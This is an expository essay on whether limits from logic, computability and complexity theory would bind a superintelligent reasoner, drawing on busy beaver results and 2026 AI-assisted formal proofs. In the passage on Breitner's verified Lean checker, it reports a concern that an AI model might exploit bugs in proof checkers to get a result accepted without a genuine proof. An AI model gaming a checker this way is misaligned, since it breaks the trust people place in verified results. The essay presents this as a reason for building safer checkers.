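# Whether a superintelligent reasoner would be bounded by formal logic and computability

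## What is being asked, and the terms needed

The question is whether results about the limits of proof and computation would bound a superintelligent reasoner, and how much those bounds would matter. A superintelligent reasoner is a hypothetical mind that far exceeds the best humans, alone or in large groups, at almost all intellectual tasks. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that some mathematical tasks are beyond any fixed set of axioms and some are beyond any computer program. Complexity theorists later studied tasks that a program can do in principle but that may take far too long, and physicists worked out limits on how fast any machine can compute and how much it can store.

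Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms with enough arithmetic in it leaves some statements undecided, so presumably even a superintelligence would have blind spots. The same theorem applies to the axioms that human mathematicians use, and they have gone on proving things for ninety years, so we cannot infer much from it about what a far better reasoner could do. Greater intelligence would not exempt a reasoner from the theorems, because none of their premises concerns intelligence. Turing's result covers every program, however clever.

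*What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a post on an online forum, gets further by asking what a self-improving AI would need. No program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever (the halting problem). That result does not apply to a program that may answer "don't know", and programmers can write a series of such programs, each more precise than the last. An AI that rewrites itself only has to analyse the particular programs it is working on, and it can drop a rewrite whose effects it cannot work out. The post still accepts computability, complexity and physics as hard limits. One reader replied that the post showed that limits exist, but not how fast or how far the improvement could go. That seems right, and more careful treatments have the same gap.

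### What counts as superintelligent

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts in virtually all domains of human activity. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably beat that group, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to 2010 technology because experts with newer tools could, in theory, build an ASI first and let it do the work. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, does not qualify because it does nothing else.

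This definition sets a minimum but no maximum. The report puts AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that no computer can run, at the top of its scale and counts everything between the minimum and AIXI as superintelligent. The definition doesn't require a system to do anything uncomputable. A system could meet it by being faster, more broadly capable and better coordinated than people, and every theorem about programs would still apply to it.

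Genewein and colleagues are explicit that an ASI would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and they list six kinds of limit.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of signals, the energy that computation costs, the speed of computation, and the information that fits in a finite space with finite energy |
| Real time | Experiments on things too complex to simulate well, such as the weather, organisms or economies, which run at the world's own pace |
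| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build with finite space and energy, and how quickly |
| Ignorance | Prediction and control, since knowledge is incomplete and measurements have finite precision |
| Complexity | Which problems a computer can solve in practice, though these are often worst-case bounds and approximate methods often do far better |
| Logic | What any program can compute and what a formal system can prove |

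They warn that the list does not easily yield predictions about whether an ASI could do some concrete thing, such as "curing" ageing, simulating a full human brain or restoring the pre-industrial climate. Gödel's theorem has no obvious bearing on whether an ASI could cure ageing, which presumably depends on biology, on how long the experiments take and on what nobody has measured yet. Even a reasoner that could answer every mathematical question instantly would have to wait for the mice in its experiments to grow old. The theorems of logic and complexity therefore cover two of the six rows, and perhaps the limits in other rows would constrain an ASI first.

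### Formal systems and proofs

A formal system consists of axioms, which are its starting statements, and rules of inference for deriving further statements. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds the essential requirement that there be a mechanical way, one a program can carry out, to check whether a given text is a proof.

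Arithmetic gives a small example. Write the whole numbers as 0, 0′, 0″ and so on, where the stroke means "the next number". Two axioms govern addition:

- x + 0 = x
- x + y′ = (x + y)′

In this notation, 1 + 1 = 2 is written 0′ + 0′ = 0″. To prove it, we use the second axiom to get 0′ + 0′ = (0′ + 0)′. By the first axiom, 0′ + 0 is 0′, so the right-hand side is 0″. Someone could check these steps without knowing what addition is. Adding a few more axioms, for multiplication and induction (if 0 has a property, and the number after any number with that property also has it, then all numbers have it), gives Peano arithmetic, the standard formal system for whole numbers. The version of set theory known as ZFC is much stronger and is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

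Proofs in formal systems used to be mostly a theoretical idea but are now a working tool. Checking such a proof is routine, even when mathematicians have failed for more than a century to find one. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for proofs that programs can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that volunteers confirmed it was correct within about a day. They needed to know only that the final statement really was the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had vetted separately, and that each step obeyed the rules, so they did not have to follow the argument. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports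 that the main theorems rest on only three standard axioms, and that the fastest checker accepted all of the roughly 1.5 million declarations in three and a quarter minutes on 64 processor threads.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible to humans and give them insight. That may well be a good view of what mathematics is for, but the theorems of Gödel and his successors concern proof in the formal sense, and the Riemann proof meets that definition.

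A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Consistency is a minimum requirement, because under the usual rules of logic an inconsistent system proves every statement. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. But a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is "7 is an even number", and whose rules derive nothing else, never contradicts itself but proves a false statement.

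In 2026, the makers of Lean had to face the question of how anyone could know that a system is sound. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof. Breitner therefore built a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement as proved. That guarantee is relative to set theory, as the Lean community blog notes, so it gives a reason to trust the checker only to people who already trust set theory. This will be a problem for a reasoner that wants to vouch for itself, because such a proof moves the trust from one system to another.

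### Truth and provability

A statement about whole numbers is true if the numbers are as it describes. For example, "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes" is true if there are no exceptions, whether or not anyone can prove it. Whether a statement is provable depends on the formal system used. A statement is independent of a system if the system can neither prove nor refute it.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem concerns what a given formal system can derive. It is often taken to show that some truths cannot be proved at all, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misunderstanding. Any statement that is unprovable in one system is trivially provable in another that includes it as an axiom.

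Anyone can add an axiom to a system. If a statement is independent of a consistent system, adding either the statement or its negation gives another consistent system, but for a statement about whole numbers at most one of the two extended systems is sound. A reasoner therefore needs some ground for preferring one axiom to the other, and the real disagreement about superintelligence is over whether it could have good reason to believe stronger axioms. Some truths of arithmetic cannot be proved even in ZFC, and to settle them a reasoner would have to go beyond the methods that mathematicians now regard as unproblematic. The incompleteness theorem leaves open whether a better mind could do that with justification. When Genewein and colleagues describe logic as limiting "what can be objectively answered or known", they claim more than the theorem supports by itself.

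### Programs, Turing machines and the Church–Turing thesis

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. Turing gave the idea a precise form in 1936 with an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a paper tape divided into squares, a scanner that reads one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table specifies whether the machine changes the symbol, moves the tape by one square, and goes into another state. Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and imitates it. Almost every modern computer is a universal machine, except that its memory is finite.

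Something is computable if some program always finishes with the right answer. An undecidable problem is a class of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. Each question in the class still has a program that answers it correctly, since one program prints "yes", another prints "no", and one of the two is right. Undecidability therefore rules out a general method, but it does not imply that any particular question is unanswerable.

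A method can also be partial. For example, a program can list all the theorems of a formal system by going through every possible text in order of length, checking whether each one is a proof, and printing the last line of each proof. If a statement is a theorem, it eventually appears in the list. If it is not, the program may search forever without showing that it is not a theorem.

All this concerns Turing machines. To get from there to "no method whatever" takes a further claim, the Church–Turing thesis. Logicians call a method effective if it meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) sets out:

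- it consists of finitely many exact instructions
- it produces the result in finitely many steps
- a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil
- it demands no insight or ingenuity from that person

The thesis is that a Turing machine can compute whatever an effective method can compute.

One argument for the Church-Turing thesis is that Church, Gödel, Turing and others defined computability in quite different ways, yet their definitions all cover the same functions. The logician Georg Kreisel asked what rules out a systematic error shared by all the definitions. The primitive recursive functions, a narrower class, once looked like a candidate for everything computable, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a computable function outside it in 1928. Turing argued more directly that a Turing machine can do the work of a clerk who calculates by rote. The clerk can distinguish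 only finitely many symbols, take in only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and pass through only finitely many relevant states of mind, and a Turing machine can copy each of these features. Turing did not regard this as a mathematical proof, and wrote of a closely related thesis that "propaganda is more appropriate to it than proof", but the Church-Turing thesis is about as well supported as an unproved claim can be.

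The thesis is about what a human clerk can compute, not about machines in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates it from the "maximality thesis", which holds that any function a machine can generate is effectively computable. The forum post mentioned above treats the two as the same, as many people do. The difference hardly matters for a superintelligence that is ordinary software, because Turing's theorems apply to programs without any thesis. It does matter for a mind that exploits some physical process no Turing machine can imitate. Whether such processes exist is a question for physics.

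### Three questions in one

Asking whether logic and computability would bound a superintelligent reasoner involves three separate questions, which may have different answers.

Are there questions that a superintelligent reasoner could never answer correctly, or never answer with good reason, even if it had as much time and memory as it needed?

**What could the reasoner settle with the time and memory it has?** A simple effective method can decide whether a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is true under all circumstances, by trying every combination of true and false for its letters. With 300 letters there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The question is therefore decidable, but this method is impractical for formulas this large. Cleverer methods are often much faster, but complexity theorists don't know how much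 faster they can get in the worst case.

**What could it establish about itself and its successors?** An AI about to replace itself with an improved version would want to know that it can trust the new version's conclusions. This can be hard for the AI to establish even when it is easy for an outsider. For example, by another of Gödel's theorems, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, but set theory can easily prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

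Each question needs different evidence. On what a reasoner could ever settle, the theorems of logic and computability are conclusive about programs and formal systems. Philosophical and physical arguments bear on whether every possible mind is one of those, and models such as AIXI describe what an agent free of the limits of computation would do. Evidence about what a reasoner could settle with finite resources comes from complexity theory, much of which rests on unproved assumptions, and from the physics of hardware and mathematical models of reasoners with limited time. The evidence on self-knowledge includes theorems, chiefly one by Martin Löb about systems that reason about their own proofs, and designs for agents that try to get around it. Real programs that modify themselves can also show whether improvement needs proof, but only at the levels of ability that exist so far. The written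 record of the debate shows what researchers assumed about ideal reasoners and how that steered their work, but not whether those assumptions were right.

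## Theorems of logic and computability: what no computable reasoner can do

Most of the limits in this area follow from one argument of Turing's, about the halting problem. Suppose somebody had a program H that took the text of any program and its input, always finished, and always printed the right answer, either "halts" or "runs for ever". In the usual modern version of the argument, we build H into another program, D, which works like this:

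1. D takes the text of some program P as its input.
2. D runs H to find out whether P would halt with P's own text as input.
3. If H prints "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H prints "runs for ever", D stops.

If D stops when run on its own text, H must have wrongly printed "runs for ever". If D never stops, H must have wrongly printed "halts". So nobody can write H. Logicians call this method diagonalisation, after the diagonal of a table with a row for each program and a column for each program's text. Given any program's text, D does the opposite of what that program does on the same text, so D would have to differ from itself.

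A similar argument applies to a checker C that is never wrong but sometimes gives no answer. Suppose D is built from C so that D stops if C prints "runs for ever" and otherwise never stops. Either answer about D on its own text would be wrong, so C prints neither, and D runs for ever. Anyone who trusts that C is never wrong can follow this reasoning and learn that D runs for ever, which C cannot work out. They could add the answer to C as a special case, but the improved checker would fail to answer for another program, which they could find in the same way.

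### From halting to incompleteness

Peano arithmetic can express claims such as "P runs forever on input x", because one can code each step of a computation as a number. If a sound formal system proved or refuted every claim of this kind, a program could decide halting by listing the system's theorems until the claim or its negation appeared. No program can decide halting, so every sound formal system can neither prove nor refute some of these claims, which is Gödel's first incompleteness theorem for sound systems. The blog post *Provability and the Halting Problem* describes this link as a failure of computability implying a failure of provability.

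We can also write down a specific claim that the system leaves open. *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* constructs one using a program M that searches for proofs in a formal system T. Given the text of a program X, M goes through every possible text in order and stops if it finds a proof in T that X runs forever on its own text. Let G be the claim that M runs forever on its own text. If T proved G, M would find the proof and stop. But T can verify any finite run step by step, so T would also prove that M stops, which would make T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it does not prove G, the search never ends, and G is true.

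T might still refute G, because a consistent but unsound system could prove the false claim that M stops. Soundness rules this out. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different statement that T can neither prove nor refute if it is consistent.

Gödel's second theorem comes from carrying out this argument inside T. We have just shown that if T is consistent, then G is true. Peano arithmetic and stronger systems can prove that conditional about themselves. If such a system also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, and we have seen that only an inconsistent system does that. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* lists what T must be able to do for the argument to work:

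- if T proves A, it also proves that A is provable
- T proves that if "A implies B" and A are both provable, then B is provable
- T proves that if A is provable, then it is provable that A is provable

Some very weak systems of arithmetic cannot prove the conditional. According to the chapter, a system's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway, since an inconsistent system can prove everything, including its own consistency. The result instead undermines David Hilbert's plan to justify strong systems such as ZFC by proving their consistency in a much weaker and safer one. ZFC can prove everything a weaker system can, so if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, no weaker system can either.

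### Tarski's and Rice's theorems

Arithmetic can define provability in a given system, because a statement is provable exactly when some number codes a proof of it. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. Suppose some formula held of exactly those numbers that code true statements of arithmetic. Using Gödel's method of coding, we could then write a statement L that is equivalent to "the formula does not hold of L's number". L would be true if and only if it was not true, so no such formula exists.

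This result is about languages, not programs, and a richer language can avoid the limit, as set theory does when it defines truth for arithmetic. The result also shows that arithmetical truth is harder to decide than halting, because arithmetic can define which programs halt. Even a reasoner with an oracle for the halting problem could not determine the truth of every statement in arithmetic.

H. Gordon Rice's theorem of 1953 extends Turing's result from halting to nearly everything else that programs do, such as sorting lists correctly. To find out whether P halts on x, we write a program Q that first runs P on x, discards the result, and then sorts its own input list. If P halts, Q sorts correctly. If P runs for ever, Q never produces anything. A program that could always tell whether another program sorts correctly could therefore decide halting, which is impossible. The same argument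 works for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, so it matters to anyone who hopes to verify an AI before running it. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as its length, or about a limited run, such as whether it stops within a million steps.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Turing (halting) | The decider is a program, always finishes, is never wrong, and has to deal with every program | There is no such decider |
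| Gödel's first | A program can check proofs in the system, which contains enough arithmetic and is consistent | Some statement of arithmetic is independent of the system |
| Gödel's second | As for the first, and the system can reason about its own proofs in the three ways listed above | The system cannot prove its own consistency |
| Tarski | The language contains arithmetic and ordinary negation, and the definition is in that same language | No formula defines truth |
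| Rice | The property concerns behaviour, some programs have it and others lack it, and the decider is as in Turing's theorem | There is no such decider |

Anyone who claims that a superintelligent reasoner would escape one of these theorems has to deny something in the middle column.

### The busy beaver function

In 1962 Tibor Radó turned the halting problem into a question about numbers. Some Turing machines with n states and two symbols run forever when started on a blank tape, and the others halt. The nth busy beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any of the halting machines takes. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

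No program can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could decide whether any n-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(n) steps, because a machine still running after that never halts. An upper bound on BB(n) would also work, so BB(n) eventually exceeds every function that a program can compute.

Some individual values can still be found. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes the obvious method, which is to list all the machines, simulate them, discard those that show signs of never halting, such as a repeating loop, and see which of the others ran longest. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports doing this for five states. An online collaboration enumerated 181,385,789 machines and decided whether each one halts, and the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) checked the whole proof. The result, BB(5) = 47,176,870,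 was the first new value in more than 40 years. According to BusyBeaverWiki's monthly newsletter *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean, except for two awkward machines, whose translations followed within two weeks.

The six-state case may be much harder. In November 2026, BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* listed the value as unknown, with a best lower bound of 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8. Here 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. The bound is a tower of tens whose height is another tower of tens, whose height is 10↑↑8. To find BB(6), somebody will have to determine whether a machine called Antihydra ever stops. It starts from 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, and it stops if the odd numbers so far ever outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally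 often, so it almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody has been able to prove it. It resembles the famous Collatz problem, which is also unsolved and also concerns repeatedly applying a simple rule to whole numbers.

ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) when n, the number of states, is large enough. One can write a Turing machine that goes through all possible proofs in ZFC and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, the machine never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem ZFC cannot prove this. If ZFC is sound, it cannot prove that the machine halts either. ZFC therefore cannot prove the value of BB(n) when n is this machine's number of states or any larger number.

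Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit machine of this sort in 2016, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* gives the later history. The record stood at 432 states from August 2025 until October 2026, when it fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215. Vladimir Reshetnikov's 215-state machine of 21 October 2026 is the smallest known. The makers of the last three machines wrote accompanying proofs in Rocq with the help of AI models. A good part of the reduction in states came from replacing ZFC with a more compact system that is consistent if and only if ZFC is. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) remarked that the system behind the 230-state machine seems to need just one pattern of axioms.

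ZFC thus reaches its limit somewhere between 6 and 215 states, and Aaronson has conjectured that the limit is at most 20. The upper bound fell from 7,910 to 215 through better programming, not through any change in what ZFC can prove. Although ZFC alone cannot settle whether the 215-state machine halts, almost every mathematician believes that ZFC is consistent, and therefore that the machine runs for ever.

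### Mistakes, luck and second thoughts

Turing's theorem also applies to an AI that improves itself by changing its own program. Savelyev (2020) points out in the introduction to *Incompleteness for Stably Sound Turing Machines* that a fixed algorithm can learn, and that the initial algorithm determines how it does so. One program can run the first version of an AI and every version that the AI turns itself into, and the theorem covers that program. The exception would be an AI that took in uncomputable information from its surroundings, which is possible only if physics supplies such information.

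A reasoner could also give up on always being right. Turing said in a 1947 lecture that the theorems apply to machines that must be infallible and don't limit the intelligence of machines that make mistakes. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Gödel proved that machines are stupid, but allowing mistakes doesn't let a reasoner settle every question correctly. A program that always gives an answer about halting must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because a list of exceptions could fix a finite number of errors, and the result would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't establish whether the errors would fall on programs that anyone cares about.

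Randomness does not free a program from these limits either. A program that flips coins can print an uncomputable sequence by printing the flips, but nobody can choose beforehand which sequence it will be. Suppose a coin-flipping program answered each halting question correctly with a probability above one half. An ordinary program could follow every possible series of flips in parallel, add up the probabilities of the runs that end in each answer, and stop when the total for one answer passed one half. It would then decide halting without any coins, which no program can do. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved a general result of this kind in 1956.

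A reasoner that can revise its answers can solve more problems. In 1965 Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold independently studied programs that may revise their answers any finite number of times. Problems that such programs can solve are now called limit-computable, and the halting problem is one of them. To solve it, a program first prints "runs for ever", then simulates the given program and changes its answer to "halts" if the simulation stops. It revises its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. But a user who sees "runs for ever" cannot tell from the output whether it is final. If ZFC is consistent, the program would show the correct answer for the 215-state machine from the start, but would give nobody any reason to believe it.

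Savelyev asks how much a machine can achieve if it may withdraw statements it has accepted, and calls such a machine stably sound if every statement it accepts and never withdraws is true. One example searches for whole-number solutions to equations with whole-number coefficients. For each equation, it accepts "this equation has no solution" until it finds a solution. The statements it never withdraws are exactly the true ones, although no program could produce the same verdicts without revisions.

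Savelyev then proves, again by diagonalisation, that no program can be stably sound and also settle on every true statement of arithmetic. Suppose a program D, given the text of any revising program, settles on "yes" if and only if that program never settles on "yes" about its own text. If D settles on "yes" about its own text, it is wrong. If it does not, "yes" is the correct answer and D has failed to settle on it. Revision lets programs settle more questions, but not all of them. For instance, no revising program always settles on the right answer about whether a program halts on all possible inputs.

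The paper is mainly about human minds, like the work of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, and Savelyev has to imagine people or a scientific community that never dies out. But the theorem applies to any program. It seems to me a better model of an intelligent machine than Turing's infallible decider, since a real machine would presumably make errors and correct them.

### Adding axioms without end

Gödel pointed out in a 1951 lecture that anyone who sees that a set of axioms is correct also sees that it is consistent, and so knows something the axioms do not prove. A reasoner that trusts ZFC can therefore add "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom, and the new system settles the 215-state machine. The new system cannot prove its own consistency, so the reasoner adds that too, and so on. *The Unprovability of Consistency* follows the process past all the finite stages by combining the whole infinite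 series into one system, stage ω, and then continuing with ω+1, ω+2 and the further infinite counting numbers called ordinals. If ZFC is sound, so is every later stage.

No program can escape incompleteness by adding axioms. If a program chooses which axioms to add, then all the axioms it will ever add make up a single formal system, and Gödel's theorem applies to that system. The much stronger axioms that set theorists have proposed about very large infinite sets don't avoid the problem either. According to BusyBeaverWiki, the amateur researcher Matthew House built a 493-state machine in February 2026 for which one such extension of ZFC cannot settle whether it halts.

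Turing had studied the process in detail in his doctoral work, published in 1939 as *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*. Stating the axioms of an infinite stage requires a program that lists the earlier stages, and many programs can describe the same ordinal. Turing proved that for every true claim of the form "this program runs for ever", there is some description of stage ω+1 at which the claim becomes provable. This looks like a way round incompleteness, at least for claims about halting.

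It works by a trick, though. Take a claim that no number is a counterexample to some rule. We write a program that lists the ordinary stages one after another and checks one number each time. If it ever finds a counterexample, it instead lists the system that comes directly after the whole list, which has as an axiom that the list is consistent. The list would then contain a proof of its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. The system after the list can prove that a counterexample would make the list inconsistent. Since it also has the axiom that the list is consistent, it proves that there is no counterexample. But the program describes a genuine series of stages only if there is no counterexample, so a reasoner would already have to know the answer to have good reason to trust this description.

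Solomon Feferman got a much stronger result in 1962. Instead of consistency statements he added reflection principles, to the effect that whatever the previous system proves is true. By Tarski's theorem no single formula of arithmetic can express this, so he used one axiom for each formula. Feferman proved that every true statement of arithmetic, and not only those about halting, is provable at some stage of such a progression. (A system cannot usefully adopt the principle about itself, because of Löb's theorem.)

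The difficulty is again in choosing the descriptions. If a program could find, for every true statement, a correct description of a stage that proves it, then another program could list all the truths of arithmetic. That program could decide any statement by waiting for it or its negation to appear, and so could solve the halting problem. Even telling which descriptions are genuine is harder than the halting problem. Feferman's theorem does show that every truth of arithmetic can be proved in some sound series of extensions. Whether a mind could find the right series by insight is a philosophical question, but a program has no general way to do it.

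### How much room is left

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test of how near the limits are, because it is equivalent to a claim that a certain program runs forever. In *Three announcements*, Aaronson reported a 744-state Turing machine, built with Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear, that halts if and only if the hypothesis has a counterexample. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (2021) concluded that computing BB(744) is at least as hard as proving or refuting the hypothesis. It is in fact harder, since ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(744). Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis while working with Claude, so we now know that the 744-state machine never halts.

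The question had been open since 1859, and the answer needed no new axioms. According to the Lean community blog, Alpöge's proof builds directly only on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of ordinary mathematics. Lean's logic is somewhat stronger than ZFC, so a proof in Lean does not guarantee one in ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki gives the same caveat about Rocq and the five-state busy beaver, but adds that the proof uses nothing beyond ordinary set theory. The same is probably true of the Riemann proof.

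*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes another case from 2026, concerning how many colours it takes to colour every point of the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years mathematicians knew only that the answer was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out 4 with a network of 1,581 points. OpenAI's AI then ruled out 5 by proving that any colouring with five colours would give rise to another, better-behaved one, and that no colouring of the better-behaved kind exists. Gasarch had at first assumed that it found a bigger network. The existing axioms were enough to rule out 5, but mathematicians had lacked the idea for the proof.

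The problems that AI solved in 2026 are a biased sample, because a problem can be solved by proof only if a proof exists. We can therefore infer little from them about the problems AI tried and failed to solve. They do show that some of the longest-standing open questions in mathematics were within reach of accepted methods. A superintelligent reasoner could prove a great deal before incompleteness stopped it. The number of solved six-state machines also rose clearly in September 2026, which BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes largely to the growing use of AI solvers.

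The theorems guarantee that every computable reasoner will fail on some question, but the question can be different for each reasoner. The proofs construct questions about the reasoner's own code or the consistency of its own axioms, which a different reasoner may find easy. For a question that people already care about, such as whether Antihydra halts, the theorems don't indicate whether it is impossible to settle in ZFC or merely difficult.

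Assuming ZFC is sound, no program can tell us, for every statement, whether ZFC settles it by proving or refuting it. If one could, we could use it to decide whether any program P halts, which is impossible. We would first check whether ZFC settles the claim that P halts. If it does, we would search until we found the proof or the refutation. If it does not, P must run forever, because ZFC can prove that any halting program halts by going through its run step by step. For the same reason, if somebody showed that ZFC cannot settle whether Antihydra halts, anyone who trusts ZFC could conclude that it runs forever.

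## Complexity theory: what cannot be done in a feasible time

A program that always finishes with the right answer may still take longer than anyone can wait. Complexity theorists study how the number of steps grows with n, the size of the input. The school method for multiplying two n-digit numbers takes about n² steps. Testing a logical formula by trying every combination of true and false for its n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. With n = 100 and a billion steps a second, n² steps take ten microseconds and 2ⁿ steps take about forty trillion years. A machine a million times faster could handle only 20 more variables in the same time, so a superintelligent reasoner would gain little here from speed alone.

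Theorists call a program efficient if its running time is polynomial, meaning it never exceeds some fixed power of n. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that this convention has odd consequences, since a program that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is much faster in practice than one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. But such cases rarely come up, and the convention ensures that an efficient program that calls another efficient program is still efficient.

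### P, NP, PSPACE and EXPTIME

| Class | Yes-or-no questions that belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A program can answer them in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | If the answer is yes, there is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time | Does this network contain 300 people who are all friends with each other? |
| PSPACE | A program can answer them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size? |
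| EXPTIME | A program can answer them in exponential time | Can White force a win from this chess position, on a board of any size? |

Lance Fortnow uses the example of the 300 friends in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Anyone can check a proposed group quickly, but no known method finds one much faster than trying every group. The general problem, for groups of any size, is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. Theorists know tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, and an efficient program for any one of them would give efficient programs for all of NP.

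Each class in the table contains the one above it. A program can search for evidence by trying every candidate in turn and reusing the same memory, so NP lies within PSPACE. A program with limited memory can pass through only exponentially many states before it repeats itself, so PSPACE lies within EXPTIME. Most theorists believe that all four classes are different, but they have proved only that P differs from EXPTIME.

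That proof, the time hierarchy theorem of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns (1965), adds a time limit to the argument about the halting problem. Let D be a program that takes another program's text, n symbols long, runs that program on its own text for at most 2ⁿ steps, and gives the opposite answer. If the time runs out, D answers "no". Suppose some program Q always gave the same answers as D, but in polynomial time. We could pad Q's text with comments that do nothing until 2ⁿ steps were more than enough for Q to finish. D would then run the padded Q to the end and give the opposite answer, so Q could not always agree with D. D therefore answers, in exponential time, a question that no program can answer in polynomial time.

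In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n-by-n board, without the fifty-move rule, is EXPTIME-complete. A polynomial-time program for perfect play on every such board could therefore be used to solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, but some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time solution. So no program, even one written by a superintelligence, can play perfect chess on boards of every size in polynomial time. No one has proved a limit of this kind for any problem in NP.

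### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

No program can decide which statements have proofs in a system such as ZFC. In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, Gödel raised a more practical problem, which was to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always do this by checking every text of that length, but there are about 2ⁿ of them, and Aaronson remarks that for n = 1000 the universe would decay into black holes and radiation before the program finished. Gödel asked whether a machine could do it in about n or n² steps. If it could, he wrote, this "would have consequences of the greatest magnitude", because mathematicians could choose a very large n and stop thinking about any yes-or-no question on which the machine found nothing, although they would still have to choose the axioms.

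If we allow any fixed power of n, Gödel's question becomes the P versus NP problem. It is in NP because a program can check a proposed proof quickly, and it is also NP-complete. If P = NP, a program could find any proof of reasonable length in polynomial time, which theorists count as reasonable. That would not help with theorems whose shortest proofs are too long to write down. Such theorems exist because provability is undecidable. If we could compute a limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement, we could decide provability by searching all proofs up to that limit.

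AI systems now find proofs without any such general method. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category*, reports that OpenAI gave about 4,000 open problems to an internal model, which solved roughly a tenth of them, using about three hours of computing on each. Nobody could have reached the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by going through texts in order. The models are evidently good at guessing where to look, at least for the sort of theorem that mathematicians try to prove. But their failure to solve the other nine tenths gives us no reason to stop thinking about those problems, as a failure by Gödel's imagined machine would. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow admits that he did not foresee this development, and asks what P = NP would still let anyone do, apart from breaking codes, that they cannot do by other means.

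### Why this boundary may matter more for minds

Aaronson thinks complexity will matter more to philosophy than computability has. One of his arguments concerns whether a computer could converse like a human. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious. A finite table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, together with what a given person would say next. A program that looks up its replies in this table would pass as human, so the task is computable, and any obstacle to machines doing it must lie outside computability theory.

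But the table would not fit in the observable universe. Anyone arguing that machines can't match people would have to claim that every program that could do so is about as inefficient as the table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for that claim and no prospect of proving it with current mathematics.

Some program correctly answers every halting question of up to a million symbols, because a finite table of answers is enough, but nobody has a feasible way to fill in or store that table. Any actual reasoner, including a superintelligent one, will face only finitely many questions in its lifetime. On those questions, it is limited by what it can find and store in time rather than by computability itself.

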